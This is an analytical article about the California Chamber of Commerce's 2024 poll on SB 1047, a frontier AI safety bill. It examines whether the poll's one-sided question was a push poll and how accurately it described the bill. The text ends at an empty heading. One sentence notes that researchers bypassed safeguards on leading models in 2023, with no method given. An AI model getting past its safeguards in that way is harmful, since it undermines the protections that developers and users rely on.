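# The California Chamber of Commerce poll on SB 1047 (2024) and the charge that it was a push poll

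## The bill and the Chamber's poll

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill on the safety of very large AI models. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote it. Both houses of the legislature passed it at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. Shortly before the final votes, the California Chamber of Commerce ("the Chamber"), a state business association that opposed the bill, publicised a poll in which 46% of likely voters opposed SB 1047 and 28% supported it. Respondents had first read a short description of the bill that gave reasons to oppose it and none to support it. Wiener called the survey a push poll, a term that strictly means campaign persuasion disguised as a survey, though people in politics also use it for any poll with a slanted question.

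### What the bill would have required

Only developers of the most expensive models would have had duties under the bill's main provisions. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), defined a "covered model" as one whose training used more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million in computing at average cloud prices. A developer who fine-tuned a covered model (adapted it with further training) would also have come under the law if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency would have set the computing thresholds, but the dollar thresholds would have stayed in the statute and risen with inflation.

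Before training such a model, a developer had to secure it against theft and tampering, build in a way to shut it down completely, and publish a redacted copy of a written safety plan. Before releasing it, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", and could not release it if an unreasonable risk remained. Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Developers also had to hire outside auditors every year from 2026, report safety incidents within 72 hours, and leave employees free to take concerns to the state.

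The state's Attorney General was the bill's main enforcer and could sue for damages, court orders and civil penalties. The largest penalties applied when a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The bill capped them at 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation and 30% for later ones.

The bill's sponsors (in California, the outside groups that promote a bill) included Economic Security California and the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation. Elon Musk endorsed the bill late in August. Anthropic, a leading AI developer, came close to endorsing it after amendments met many of its objections. Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist, reported in The American Prospect that OpenAI, Google, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the startup accelerator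 Y Combinator opposed it. Eight Democratic members of Congress from California asked Newsom for a veto on 15 August, and Nancy Pelosi, the former House Speaker, publicly opposed the bill the next day.

The Chamber helped organise this opposition. In an article of 9 August, CalChamber (2024) described a coalition of business and industry groups that it led, and pointed to further criticism from academic AI researchers at seven University of California campuses, Stanford and the University of Southern California. CalChamber is separate from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which sent Newsom its own veto request on 22 August.

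### From the Senate to the governor's desk

The Senate first passed SB 1047 on 21 May 2024. LegiScan's *Votes* (2024) lists 32 senators in favour, one against and seven not voting. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, *SB 1047* (2024), has the same 32–1 count.

In mid-August Wiener accepted substantial amendments. The successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) show what changed. The earlier version would have created a Frontier Model Division, a new state office to review developers' yearly certifications, write regulations and charge fees. Developers would have signed those certifications under penalty of perjury. The amendments removed the division and the perjury clause, and sent developers' statements and incident reports to the Attorney General instead. They kept a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, which could approve or block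 regulations updating the definition of a covered model. The amendments also brought the start of compulsory audits forward from 2028 to 2026, so not all of them favoured industry.

The Assembly voted on the afternoon of 28 August. The official count, recorded in the California Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024), was 48 in favour and 16 against. Some accounts used an earlier, partial count. The American Prospect reported 41–9 and said the full tally would come that night. The Senate had to vote again because the Assembly had amended the bill, and it approved the new version 30–9 on 29 August.

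### How the poll was done

Bold Decision, a polling firm, interviewed 1,005 Californians online from 9 to 12 August 2024. The interviews ended just before the amendments, and the Chamber publicised the results after them. All respondents were "likely voters", meaning that the firm judged them likely to vote in the November general election.

The main source for the survey is *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (2024), a three-page memo by Rosenblatt, a partner at the firm. He addressed it to "Interested Parties" and did not name a client. Lovely linked the survey to the Chamber in The American Prospect, describing how the Chamber promoted the results and quoting a reply on its behalf about the wording. There is little reason to doubt this link, because the Chamber used the same firm, alongside a second one, for its own statewide voter survey that November, according to CalChamber's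 *The People's Voice* (2025).

Rosenblatt gives an overall margin of error of 3.09 percentage points at 95% confidence, which measures random sampling error. If a pollster took many random samples of the same size from the same population and asked each the same question, about 95% of the results would fall within the margin of the answer the whole population would have given. For a share *p* of *n* respondents, the margin is roughly 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). It is widest when *p* is one half, and with 1,005 respondents that comes to 3.09 points, the figure in the memo. The margin on a gap between two answers is wider. For 46% against 28% it is about 5.2 points, so chance alone is very unlikely to produce the 18-point gap.

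But the margin-of-error formula accounts only for chance. It assumes a random sample, and Rosenblatt does not explain how the firm recruited its online respondents or whether it weighted their answers to match the electorate. The formula also leaves out errors caused by misjudging who will vote, by the order of the questions, and by their wording. If Bold Decision had asked a random sample of a million people the same question, the margin would have shrunk to a tenth of a point, but any bias from the wording would have stayed the same.

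### The five published questions

The first two questions were ordinary warm-ups. Asked how much they had heard recently about AI, 42% of respondents answered "a lot", 45% "some", 12% "just a little" and 2% "nothing at all". Their general view of AI was positive for 33%, negative for 26% and neutral for 37%, with 4% unsure. Respondents were therefore slightly more positive than negative about AI before they read anything about the economy or the law.

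Persuasive material first appeared in the third question. Respondents read that California had long been a global leader in technology, that many people expected AI to benefit everyday consumers, and that experts thought AI could bring $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million new jobs to California in the next five years. Rosenblatt names no source for the estimate. After reading this, respondents rated how important it was for California to lead the AI industry: 42% chose "very important", 38% "somewhat important", 10% "only a little important" and 10% "not at all important". The memo's headline that four in five voters want California to lead is based on this question.

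The question about SB 1047 came next, with the jobs and the investment still fresh in respondents' minds. It had four parts:

- Respondents read that lawmakers in Sacramento had proposed a law to create "a new California state regulatory agency" with power over how companies could develop AI models.
- They read that "small startup companies" might have to pay "tens of millions of dollars in fines". The trigger for the fines was a failure to "implement orders from state bureaucrats".
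- They read that, in the view of "some", "burdensome regulations like SB 1047" could drive companies out of the state or the country, "taking investment and jobs away from California".
- The survey then asked whether, "given everything you just read", they supported or opposed "a proposal like SB 1047".

The question did not explain what the bill was for. It left out safety testing, weapons, cyberattacks, and the $100 million threshold, and it mentioned that "some" worried about jobs without giving an opposing view. This imbalance is separate from how well the wording matched the bill, since a question can be entirely accurate and still give only one side.

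Of the respondents, 11% strongly supported the proposal, 18% somewhat supported it, 26% were neutral, 25% somewhat opposed it and 21% strongly opposed it. Rosenblatt reports totals of 28% in support and 46% opposed. The two support figures add up to 29% and all five to 101%, which he attributes to rounding. Opponents were the largest group but not a majority, and more than a quarter of respondents were neutral even after reading the case against the bill.

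The fifth question asked where government could best address policies for the safe and responsible development of AI. A federal approach drew 51%, a state approach 25%, and 24% did not know. The question was neutrally worded, but respondents had just read about state bureaucrats fining startups, which may have influenced their answers. The size of any such effect is unknown without a version of the survey in a different order.

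The poll may have included other questions. Rosenblatt presents these five, with their full wording, as "key highlights" and never describes them as the complete questionnaire. He also writes that voters "express great concern" that laws such as SB 1047 would hamper innovation and harm jobs, but the five questions don't support this. None of them asked respondents whether they had that concern. The survey presented it as an argument and then asked about the bill. Either an unpublished question measured the concern directly, or he inferred it from the 46%.

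### Release and veto

Politico's newsletter on California politics made the result public just before the final floor votes. According to The American Prospect, the Chamber did not publish the full results at the same time, but quietly added them "sometime in the afternoon or evening". Readers of the newsletter could therefore see the 46% and the 28% before they could check how the question was worded. They did have some reason for doubt, because the newsletter also mentioned other polling with a very different result, including a new survey by the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours AI regulation, which found 70% in support. The Assembly voted between 3:33 and 3:48 p.m., judging by the times in its journal, so it is unclear whether the wording was public by then.

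If the Chamber hoped to stop the bill in the legislature, the poll failed. Opponents could still try to persuade Newsom, and by late August a veto was their best remaining chance. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) had already asked him for one, arguing that the bill was premature and would duplicate federal efforts.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings. He argued that smaller models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public a false sense of security. He also wanted rules that could adapt as the technology changed. Wiener called the veto "a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations" in his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*.

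There seems to be no evidence that the poll influenced Newsom's decision. His main objections were to the bill's design and had little in common with Bold Decision's question, which focused on startups, fines and companies leaving the state. Members of his own party in Congress and some of the largest companies in California were also pressuring him, so the effect of one survey would be hard to isolate.

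## The push-poll charge and the Chamber's answer

Garrison Lovely made the charge in an American Prospect article headlined "Tech Industry Uses Push Poll to Stop California AI Bill", published on 28 August 2024, the day the Assembly voted on the bill. He quoted three critics of the survey. Wiener, who wrote the bill, called the question about SB 1047 the "most over the top, manipulative push poll question I've ever seen" and complained that it described "a made-up bill no one is authoring".

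Teri Olle also had a stake in the bill, as director of Economic Security California, one of its co-sponsors. She called the poll "questionable at best and devious at worst" and accused the Chamber of trying to manipulate public opinion instead of honestly measuring it. The bill's supporters used polls too, and one co-sponsor commissioned the survey reported in Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024).

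Lovely did not name the third critic he quoted, a Democratic strategist who he said had no connection to the bill. The strategist called the question "really badly biased" and an example of "bad polling practice". Of the three critics, only the strategist had no declared interest, though readers can't check this because the source is anonymous. Lovely was writing a book on the race to build superintelligent AI and was plainly critical of the industry's campaign. The Prospect later corrected his article, which had wrongly suggested that a partner at Andreessen Horowitz saw the poll data early.

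Olle and the strategist both thought it telling that such a loaded question had produced only 46% opposition. That inference is weaker than it sounds, because 26% of respondents answered "neutral," which made a majority harder to reach. Among those who picked a side, about 62% opposed the bill.

After the veto, Scott Alexander repeated the accusation on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. Alexander, who openly supported SB 1047 and drew on anonymous sources among its backers, wrote that opponents had released a "biased poll" to confuse people. He parodied the poll's question as one about a "HORRIBLE BILL" that would "DEVASTATE INNOVATION", but the real wording was milder. He added no new evidence about the survey. Critics had also attacked polls favourable to the bill, as AIPI acknowledged in *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*.

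### The Chamber's reply, and a better one

Denise Davis, replying to Lovely for the Chamber, wrote that the question came directly from language in the bill and highlighted the text on financial penalties for developers. Rosenblatt, who ran the survey, did not comment before the article appeared.

Davis's defence covers only part of the question. The bill did contain penalties, but the claim that it would drive companies out of the state, which the survey attributed to "some", was a prediction used to argue against SB 1047. The Chamber was making a similar argument itself. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024), an appeal to Assembly members from the Chamber and its allies, warned that the bill threatened California's place as home to the leading AI companies, and that the damage would spread to startups and small businesses. Davis's reply, as Lovely reported it, does not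 explain why respondents read a short version of the opposition's case but none of the supporters' case.

The Chamber could have made a stronger defence by describing the poll as a message test, a survey that measures how people respond to arguments a campaign might use. Campaigns run these routinely, and testing a harsh argument requires including it in the survey. Bold Decision also put its name to the survey, interviewed an ordinary number of people and published the exact wording, which allowed critics to object to it.

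Pollsters have defended more aggressive surveys than this one. In 2017 a conservative group polled 341 likely voters in a Virginia legislative race and asked a series of questions about positions it attributed to Danica Roem, the Democratic candidate. It tested nothing negative about her opponent. Roem called the survey a push poll. *Please Don't Call It a Push Poll*, a Roll Call column, rejected the label and cited several pollsters who said a survey does not always need equal numbers of messages for each side. Adding messages can even harm a survey, because each one influences the answers to later questions.

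### AAPOR's definition

The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), a professional body for pollsters, defined push polls in a 2007 statement, which it updated in 2015, as telephone calls disguised as research that aim to persuade large numbers of voters and affect elections. This definition excludes genuine surveys, even biased ones. Mark Blumenthal, a former campaign pollster, explained in HuffPost during the 2008 presidential campaign that the callers aren't trying to measure anything. They use very short, often automated calls to spread a damaging message to tens of thousands of voters or more. In its *Statement on Push Polling*, the American Association of Political Consultants puts the typical length at 30 to 60 seconds, compared with at least five minutes for a genuine poll.

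The table applies AAPOR's lists of push-poll warning signs and usual features of legitimate message tests to the Chamber's survey. The last row, on published results, is not an AAPOR criterion. It is included because someone who only wants to spread a message has little reason to count the answers.

| Criterion | AAPOR's guidance | The Chamber's poll | Sign of a push poll? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people reached | Push polls often reach many thousands; message tests usually have 400 to 1,500 interviews | 1,005 interviews | No |
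| Number of questions | Push polls ask one or a few, all on a single candidate or issue | At least five, on AI in general as well as SB 1047; total not disclosed | Probably not |
| Named firm | Push pollsters give no name or a false one | The memo names Bold Decision; it does not reveal whether respondents saw the name | Probably not |
| One-sided description | Push polls are uniformly negative or positive; message tests usually mention both sides | The description of SB 1047 gave only reasons to oppose it | Yes |
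| Random sample | Message tests use one; push polls do not | Not disclosed | Unknown |
| Demographic questions | Message tests usually ask about age, education and party | None published; the memo mentions "subgroups" without describing them | Unknown |
| Published results | No criterion | Results and wording for five questions | No |

Some of these criteria do not suit an online survey, because AAPOR wrote them for telephone calls. For example, AAPOR expects an interviewer to name the call centre at the start, but an online questionnaire has no interviewer. Random sampling is also a less useful test online. Many genuine online polls rely on volunteers, so a volunteer sample would not make this a push poll.

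It would raise a problem with the margin of error, though. AAPOR's *Disclosure Standards* (April 2021) allow pollsters who use non-random samples to report a measure of precision only if they explain in detail the statistical model behind it. Rosenblatt's memo has no such explanation, and it also omits the sponsor's name and the account of the weighting, both of which the standards require. AAPOR accepts that pollsters may withhold the client's name from respondents, since knowing it could bias their answers, but expects them to disclose it when they release the results. These disclosure failures give no reason to think the interviews were fake.

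The survey therefore fits the strict definition of a push poll poorly, mainly because it was so small. California had more than 22 million registered voters, and the survey reached roughly one in 22,000 of them. Polling so few people would have been a waste of money if the aim was to turn the public against the bill. SB 1047 was also not on the ballot. Legislators and the governor would decide whether it became law, and the Chamber could use the poll to influence them only by publicising the result.

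### A push question

Pollsters have another term, "push question", for a question in a real survey that gives respondents loaded information and then asks for their reaction. The strategist used the term when talking to Lovely, and it fits the one-sided question about SB 1047 well.

Wiener's looser use of "push poll" has a long history too. In February 2000, John McCain's presidential campaign accused George W. Bush's of push polling in South Carolina, over a survey with hostile questions about McCain's record on taxes. Bush's campaign replied that the survey was a real poll. McCain's spokesman said the number of people called was irrelevant and that what mattered was distorted negative information presented as fact.

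Saletan (2000), in *Push Me, Poll You*, went further and called the distinction between push polls and message tests "a sham". He argued that campaigns pay pollsters to find out which claims will turn voters against an opponent, so both practices serve to push people. He is right about the motive, but the two practices deceive people to different degrees, and Saletan himself thought push polling was worse because it was more dishonest. People who answer a message test are taking part in the research they agreed to, and the campaign uses their answers, whereas push pollers trick people into listening to an advertisement.

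### Publishing a message test as public opinion

*Forecasting Issue Elections through Message Testing* sets out the three steps a message test normally has. The pollster asks for people's view before giving them any information, presents the messages, then asks for their view again. The first answer measures current opinion. The second is a forecast of what people might think after hearing the campaign's arguments, and the change between the two shows how well the arguments work.

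Rosenblatt's memo reports only the answers respondents gave after hearing the arguments in the question, so the published figures can't show how much those arguments changed opinion. The arguments had a large effect if 30% of respondents had opposed SB 1047 at the start, but none if 46% already had. Bold Decision may have asked an earlier question that the Chamber did not release, but there is no sign of one. The Virginia poll did have a baseline. It asked about the two candidates before respondents heard anything against Roem, who trailed by 46% to 44% at that point.

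This makes the 46% a poor measure of what Californians thought in August 2024, since most of them had not read the survey's description of the bill. A national poll from March 2016 gives some idea of how much a one-sided introduction can matter. NBC News and the Wall Street Journal split 1,200 registered voters at random and asked each half about the vacant Supreme Court seat. In the half asked a fairly neutral question, 48% wanted the Senate to vote that year on President Obama's nominee and 37% wanted it to wait. The other half first read about the Senate's constitutional responsibility and the Republicans' refusal to hold hearings, and they disapproved of that refusal by two to one. The comparison isn't clean, because the questions differed as well as the introductions. iMediaEthics' *Why the Recent NBC/WSJ Poll on the SCOTUS Nomination Misleads* objected to presenting the second result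 as current opinion. It would allow no substantive information before the question, a standard that would also rule out questions giving both sides.

In Monmouth University Polling Institute's *Adventures in Campaign Message Polling, part 1* (2010), Patrick Murray, who directed the institute, described a memo from a New Jersey congressman's pollster that showed the congressman 17 points ahead. Murray suspected that respondents had heard campaign messages before they gave their preference. The pollster addressed the memo to "Interested Parties", as Rosenblatt did his, and political websites and newsletters spread the number. "The message testing poll becomes the message!" Murray wrote. In the institute's *Adventures in Campaign Message Polling, part 2* (2010), he argued that releasing an after-the-messages result without its context misrepresents the electorate, because the respondents know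 things that ordinary voters don't.

Rosenblatt printed the question in full and introduced the result with the words "when presented information", though he didn't mention that all of the information counted against the bill. But his heading gave the two percentages without that context, and by the end of the same paragraph he concluded that "almost half of voters are opposed". The survey can't support that conclusion, because it shows at most that almost half of respondents were opposed after reading the case against the bill. AAPOR's *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), the current version of its rules, requires researchers to ensure that the findings they report are balanced and accurate.

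News organisations can also stop such a figure from spreading. ABC News, for example, checks questionnaires for leading wording and requires the full questionnaire and the sponsor's name before it uses a poll (Langer, 2025, *ABC News' polling methodology and standards*). ABC News would probably have rejected the Chamber's poll.

### Truth and fairness

Message tests have to meet ethical standards even if they stay private. AAPOR accepts that they may need the tone of a campaign advertisement, but it holds them to the same standards as any other poll. They should not contain false or misleading statements, and they should treat respondents with fairness and respect.

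Thomas Guterbock, a former head of AAPOR's standards committee, and Deborah Rexrode tried 36 versions of a political message test on 2,500 people online in March 2009. They reported for the University of Virginia Center for Politics that respondents whose own party was attacked found the survey fairer and more believable when it included a few messages for the other side, warned them what was coming and asked less pushy follow-up questions. They measured how people felt about the interview, not the accuracy of the results, but their findings suggest that the Chamber could have tested its arguments without leaving out the other side entirely.

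The industry agrees less on whether the claims in a poll's questions must be true. The Insights Association, a trade body for market researchers, says that a serious poll can include push questions with "even incorrect information" and still be a poll. This concerns only what counts as a poll, so it is compatible with AAPOR's view that such a question is unethical. Blumenthal, who had helped design hundreds of surveys with message tests, considered arguments over the push-poll label "brain-dead". He wanted reporters to spend less time on the label and more on checking whether the claims in the questions were true.

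## Whether the question described the bill accurately

Wiener complained of "a made-up bill", while the Chamber replied that the question came directly from the bill's language. Whether the question was accurate depends partly on the version of SB 1047, which changed substantially in August 2024. During the interviews, the current text was the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) as amended on 3 July. When the Chamber publicised the results, the Assembly was about to vote on the text as amended on 22 August.

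Much of the question has some basis in the July version, so calling it "made-up" is an overstatement. The Chamber's reply is also wrong, because the most loaded phrases aren't in the bill. Neither version contains "bureaucrats", and each mentions "startups" only once, in a passage about giving them access to computing power.

### A new regulatory agency

The July version did create a new state office with regulatory powers. The Frontier Model Division would have been part of the existing Government Operations Agency, under a new five-member Board of Frontier Models. The division would have reviewed certifications, charged fees, advised the Attorney General on possible violations, and issued guidance and standards. By 2027 it would also have had to issue regulations updating how much computing brought a model under the law. It seems fair to call this a "new California state regulatory agency".

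The added claim that the agency would "determine how AI models can be developed" was an exaggeration. The bill itself set the main requirements, and developers wrote their own safety plans. They had to "consider" the division's guidance, which is a weaker duty than following it. The division could not license a model, block its release or fine anyone. In June the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) had already stressed that the bill created no licensing regime and that only the legislature could change the $100 million threshold. The division might still have had some indirect influence in court. It was to draft model jury instructions that took account of its own regulations, though the state's Judicial Council could decline to adopt them.

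By late August the claim about a new agency was also out of date, because the amendments had removed the division. MultiState's *California Committee Advances Major AI Legislation But with Changes* called this the biggest change to the bill. Under the new text, the Government Operations Agency would have written the regulations, including binding rules for audits. The board, which was still a new state body, would have had to approve them.

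Bold Decision can't be blamed for leaving out amendments made after its interviews. But the Chamber promoted the result after those amendments had removed the Frontier Model Division from the bill, and Rosenblatt's memo does not mention the change.

### Fines on small startups

The bill capped fines at 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation, and at 30% for any later one. Both versions of the bill applied these caps only to violations from 1 January 2026 onwards.

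| Computing cost (*C*) | Maximum for a first violation | Maximum for a later violation |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $1 million | $3 million |
| $100 million | $10 million | $30 million |
| $200 million | $20 million | $60 million |

The bill covered a newly trained model only if it cost more than $100 million, so the developer could have faced a fine of just over $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a second. "Tens of millions" reasonably describes those amounts, but "small startup companies" is misleading.

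The best evidence on this comes from a study promoted by the Chamber, which opposed the bill. Encina Advisors' *Economic Impacts of 2024 Bills* (2024) reports that AI startups in the San Francisco Bay Area raised $27.4 billion in 803 deals in 2023. That is an average of about $34 million per deal, which would pay for roughly a third of the computing for the cheapest covered model if none of it went to salaries. The typical deal was probably much smaller, since a few huge investments raise the average. Investors counted companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic as startups, and these companies could have owed the fines, but they were worth many billions of dollars. According to The American Prospect, no known model had yet cost $100 million to train.

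A smaller company was more likely to fall under the bill by fine-tuning someone else's covered model. The July version set a computing threshold for fine-tuning, 3 × 10^25 operations, but no minimum cost. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, fine-tuning at the threshold would cost $30 million, and less as computing became cheaper. The August version added a $10 million minimum.

Neither version made clear whether *C* for a fine-tuned model included the original developer's spending. If *C* excluded that spending, a company just over the $10 million line could have owed up to about $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. If *C* included it, the maximums would have been at least $11 million and $33 million. The second reading comes closest to the startup in the poll, though few people would call a company small if it could spend $10 million on one round of fine-tuning.

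Encina Advisors argued that startups could not be sure they were exempt. Citing a Q&A from Andreessen Horowitz, they asked whether the $100 million included researchers' salaries or the cost of acquiring data. The July text had already excluded both, since it counted only the cost of computing. Their better question was whether a company that fine-tuned a model had to include the cost of the original.

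They also warned that more startups would come under the bill as computing power grew. The concern was fair for fine-tuning under the July version. It was weaker for new models, which had to exceed both the computing threshold and the $100 million cost threshold. Cheaper computing would have made the first easier to exceed but the second harder.

The bill could also have hurt startups without fining them. In a letter to lawmakers quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory, Meta vice president Rob Sherman warned that the bill would "jeopardize open-source models relied on by startups and small businesses". If large developers had stopped releasing such models for fear of liability, small companies would have lost useful tools. The Chamber could have tested that argument accurately, but it asked about fines instead.

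### Orders from state bureaucrats

The claim that startups would be fined if they "don't implement orders from state bureaucrats" was the least accurate part of the question. The fines were for breaking requirements in the bill, such as the duties to have a safety plan and to report serious incidents. Neither version gave officials a general power to order a company to change a model and fine it for refusing. The closest power was to request certain documents, which developers had to hand over. In the August version, for example, a developer had to show the Attorney General its unredacted safety plan on request.

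The state could impose a fine only by winning a civil lawsuit. The bill did not name a court, but such a case would normally begin in a California superior court. In the July version, the Attorney General could sue over any provision, and the Labor Commissioner could sue over some violations of the whistleblower protections. In the August version, only the Attorney General could bring enforcement suits. Both versions let employees who suffered retaliation ask a court for temporary protection.

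The July version of the bill was harsher than the poll's critics acknowledged. It allowed the full percentage fine for any violation by a developer, so a company could in theory have owed $10 million for a missed filing that hurt nobody. The August version limited these fines to violations that caused harm or posed an imminent risk.

The July version would also have let judges order a developer to modify, shut down or delete a model, but only if it had caused harm or posed an imminent risk. The August version dropped that condition for court orders. Lovely wrote that the Attorney General could sue if a model had caused harm or imminently threatened public safety. This described the amended bill too narrowly, because that condition applied to the large fines, while the Attorney General could have sought a court order over other violations. Both versions also allowed damages and set no cap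 on them.

### Companies leaving the state

The question attributed to "some" the prediction that companies would leave, and some people did predict this. In a study dated 12 August, the last day of the interviews, Encina Advisors went further than the poll, concluding that "substantial portions" of California's AI-related industries would close or move out of state. The Chamber promoted this conclusion in *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy/Industry, Study Concludes* (2024).

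The study offers little support for such a strong claim. Encina Advisors did not estimate how many companies or jobs would leave, and said the loss was difficult to quantify. Most of its figures show how much California had to lose. For example, the state had 32 of the 50 most promising private AI companies on a Forbes list, and one research sector employed 111,259 people. But that sector covers research in the physical, engineering and life sciences, so many of its workers may have had nothing to do with AI. Encina also described a rise in capital gains tax revenue from $7.6 billion to $17.6 billion as a 32% increase, when it was about 132%, and the Chamber repeated the error.

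Encina Advisors had a better argument about established companies. They pointed out that researchers in 2023 had bypassed the safeguards of several leading models, including ChatGPT and Claude. A developer might therefore be unable to affirm that its model posed no unreasonable risk. This was a serious problem with the July version, which required safety plans to provide "reasonable assurance" against such risks. The August version instead required developers to take "reasonable care", which is easier to do when nobody can make a model completely secure.

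Supporters of the bill replied that companies could not avoid it by moving. The American Prospect reported that the bill would apply to anyone doing business in California, and the text is consistent with this. The final version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) defined a developer by the model it trained and did not mention where the company was based. A company that moved to Texas would probably still have had to comply unless it stopped selling to Californians, which would have meant giving up one of the world's largest markets. Courts might have had to decide how far the state could regulate training done elsewhere, but this uncertainty gave companies only a weak reason to move.

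Lovely asked researchers at leading AI companies about an exodus, and they dismissed the idea, one calling it "complete nonsense". They were anonymous, and he does not say how many there were. Gandhi (2024), in *California shouldn't buy Big Tech talking point that AI regulation will hurt*, also rejected the idea that the bill would decide whether AI development stayed in the state, but his organisation, Encode Justice, co-sponsored the bill.

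Newsom vetoed the bill, so nobody can check the prediction directly. California has kept its lead without the bill. Fan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and California's Future*, counted 33 of the top 50 private AI companies there.

### What respondents did not learn

The question's most important omission was the $100 million threshold, which would have shown respondents that the warning about small startups was misleading. The question also left out the bill's safety purpose, so respondents could not tell from it that the fines were meant to help prevent disasters.

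The question also omitted CalCompute, a public computing cluster for AI research planned in both versions of the bill. Wiener said in the Assembly committee's analysis that it would let startups, researchers and community groups take part in developing large AI systems. CalCompute depended on the legislature providing money later, so its benefit was uncertain, but a fair account of the bill's effect on startups would have mentioned it.

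### The 11 million jobs

Just before the question about SB 1047, the poll included an estimate that AI could bring California up to 11 million new jobs in five years. The estimate seems to have no public source.

The figure is highly implausible. It works out at 2.2 million jobs a year, but the California Employment Development Department's *Unemployment Rate is 5.3 Percent* (2024) put the state's total gain over the year to August 2024 at 287,100. Even in the 50 months after April 2020, as the economy recovered from the first pandemic lockdowns, the state gained only about 3.1 million jobs, according to the department's *Unemployment Rate Remained 5.2 Percent* (2024).

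California also seems to have had too few available workers to fill 11 million new jobs. The Center for Jobs and the Economy's *Quick Facts California Employment Report for August 2024* (2024) gives an unemployment rate of 5.3%, with just over a million people out of work. This implies a labour force of about 19 million, so the new jobs would equal more than half of it. The state's whole tech industry had about 1.4 million jobs in late 2023, according to a count by the same centre reported in KQED's *Why California's Tech Industry Tax Contributions Are a Double-Edged Sword*.

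A similar number appears in a 2025 World Economic Forum survey, which the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) cites. Employers' answers suggested that AI and related technology would create 11 million jobs worldwide and replace 9 million. The survey came out after the poll, so it can't be the source. The poll's figure may originally have been an estimate for a much larger area, but this is only a guess.

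So far there is no sign of a boom on that scale. California's unemployment rate was still 5.3% in April 2026, according to the Miami Herald's *AI boom fuels California growth but leaves more workers jobless*. The $400 billion of investment in the same question was much more plausible. It works out to $80 billion a year, about three times what Bay Area AI startups raised in 2023.

The jobs claim gave respondents a greatly exaggerated idea of what was at stake, though the words "could" and "up to" make it hard to call false. They read it just before reading that SB 1047 might drive jobs away.

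### The memo's summary

Rosenblatt also overstated his results. No published question measured the "great concern" about innovation and jobs in his summary, and the question about the bill didn't mention innovation. It did mention jobs, but only 21% of respondents strongly opposed the bill after reading that the state might lose some, which is weak evidence of "great concern" among voters in general.

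He also wrote that voters had "serious concerns" about state regulation such as SB 1047. The published question behind this claim was only whether the federal or state government was better placed to make AI policy, and people can prefer a national law without being worried about a state one.

Other parts of the summary have the same problem. Rosenblatt reported that voters "generally feel positive" about AI, although 33% held a positive view. He also wrote that they "recognize the rich history" of California and Silicon Valley in driving innovation, but no published question asked about that history. Respondents had read about it in the introduction to the question on whether California should lead the AI industry.

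## What other polls of the bill found

A majority of respondents supported SB 1047 in all seven other polls of the general electorate that covered the bill in 2024. Six of these polls came from groups that had sponsored the bill or wanted stricter AI rules, so they need the same scrutiny as the Chamber's poll.

Two of the other polls gave respondents only the supporters' case. David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024) reports interviews with 800 likely voters in May. Respondents read that companies would have to test their most powerful AI systems before release, add "reasonable safeguards" if a system could cause a catastrophe, and answer to the Attorney General if they didn't. Support was 77% and rose to 82% after respondents heard more about the bill's main provisions. The Center for AI Safety, whose lobbying arm co-sponsored the bill, commissioned the survey. Neither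 the published summary nor the Chamber's memo names a client.

Economic Security Project Action's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024), a national YouGov poll of registered voters in September, used almost the same description and found that 78% supported the bill. Teri Olle, who had accused the Chamber of trying to manipulate public opinion, promoted this result three weeks later in an Economic Security Project Action press release. The description was much closer to the bill than the Chamber's and had no phrase as loaded as "state bureaucrats", but it was just as one-sided.

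The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) polled Californians three times over the summer. Its *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) found 59% support in July, and its *Poll* found 65% in early August. The American Prospect reported 70% support in a third survey, released by the end of August. In September AIPI ran a fourth poll with Dean Ball, a critic of the bill. The remaining survey came from three California universities, and Hetrick (2024) summarised it for the University of Southern California in *Poll*.

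| Poll | Dates in 2024 | Sample and margin of error | Kind of question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research, for the Center for AI Safety | 18–22 May | 800 likely California voters, ±3.5 | One-sided, favourable | 77% support |
| AIPI | 9 July | 1,000 California voters, ±5.2 | Two-sided | 59% support, 20% oppose |
| AIPI | 4–5 August | 1,000 California voters, ±4.9 | Probably two-sided | 65% support, 25% oppose |
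| Bold Decision, for the Chamber | 9–12 August | 1,005 likely California voters, ±3.09 | One-sided, unfavourable | 28% support, 46% oppose |
| AIPI, as reported by The American Prospect | Released by 28 August | California voters, ±4.2 | Probably two-sided | 70% support |
| YouGov, for Economic Security Project Action | 11–13 September | 1,136 registered voters nationwide, ±3.1 | One-sided, favourable | 78% support, 12% oppose |
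| AIPI with Dean Ball | 13–14 September | 1,018 likely California voters, ±3.5 | Two-sided | 62% support, 25% oppose |
| Three California universities, as reported by Hetrick | 12–25 September | 1,685 likely California voters, ±2.4 | Not stated in Hetrick's summary | 56.9% support, 14.7% oppose |

### AIPI's two-sided question

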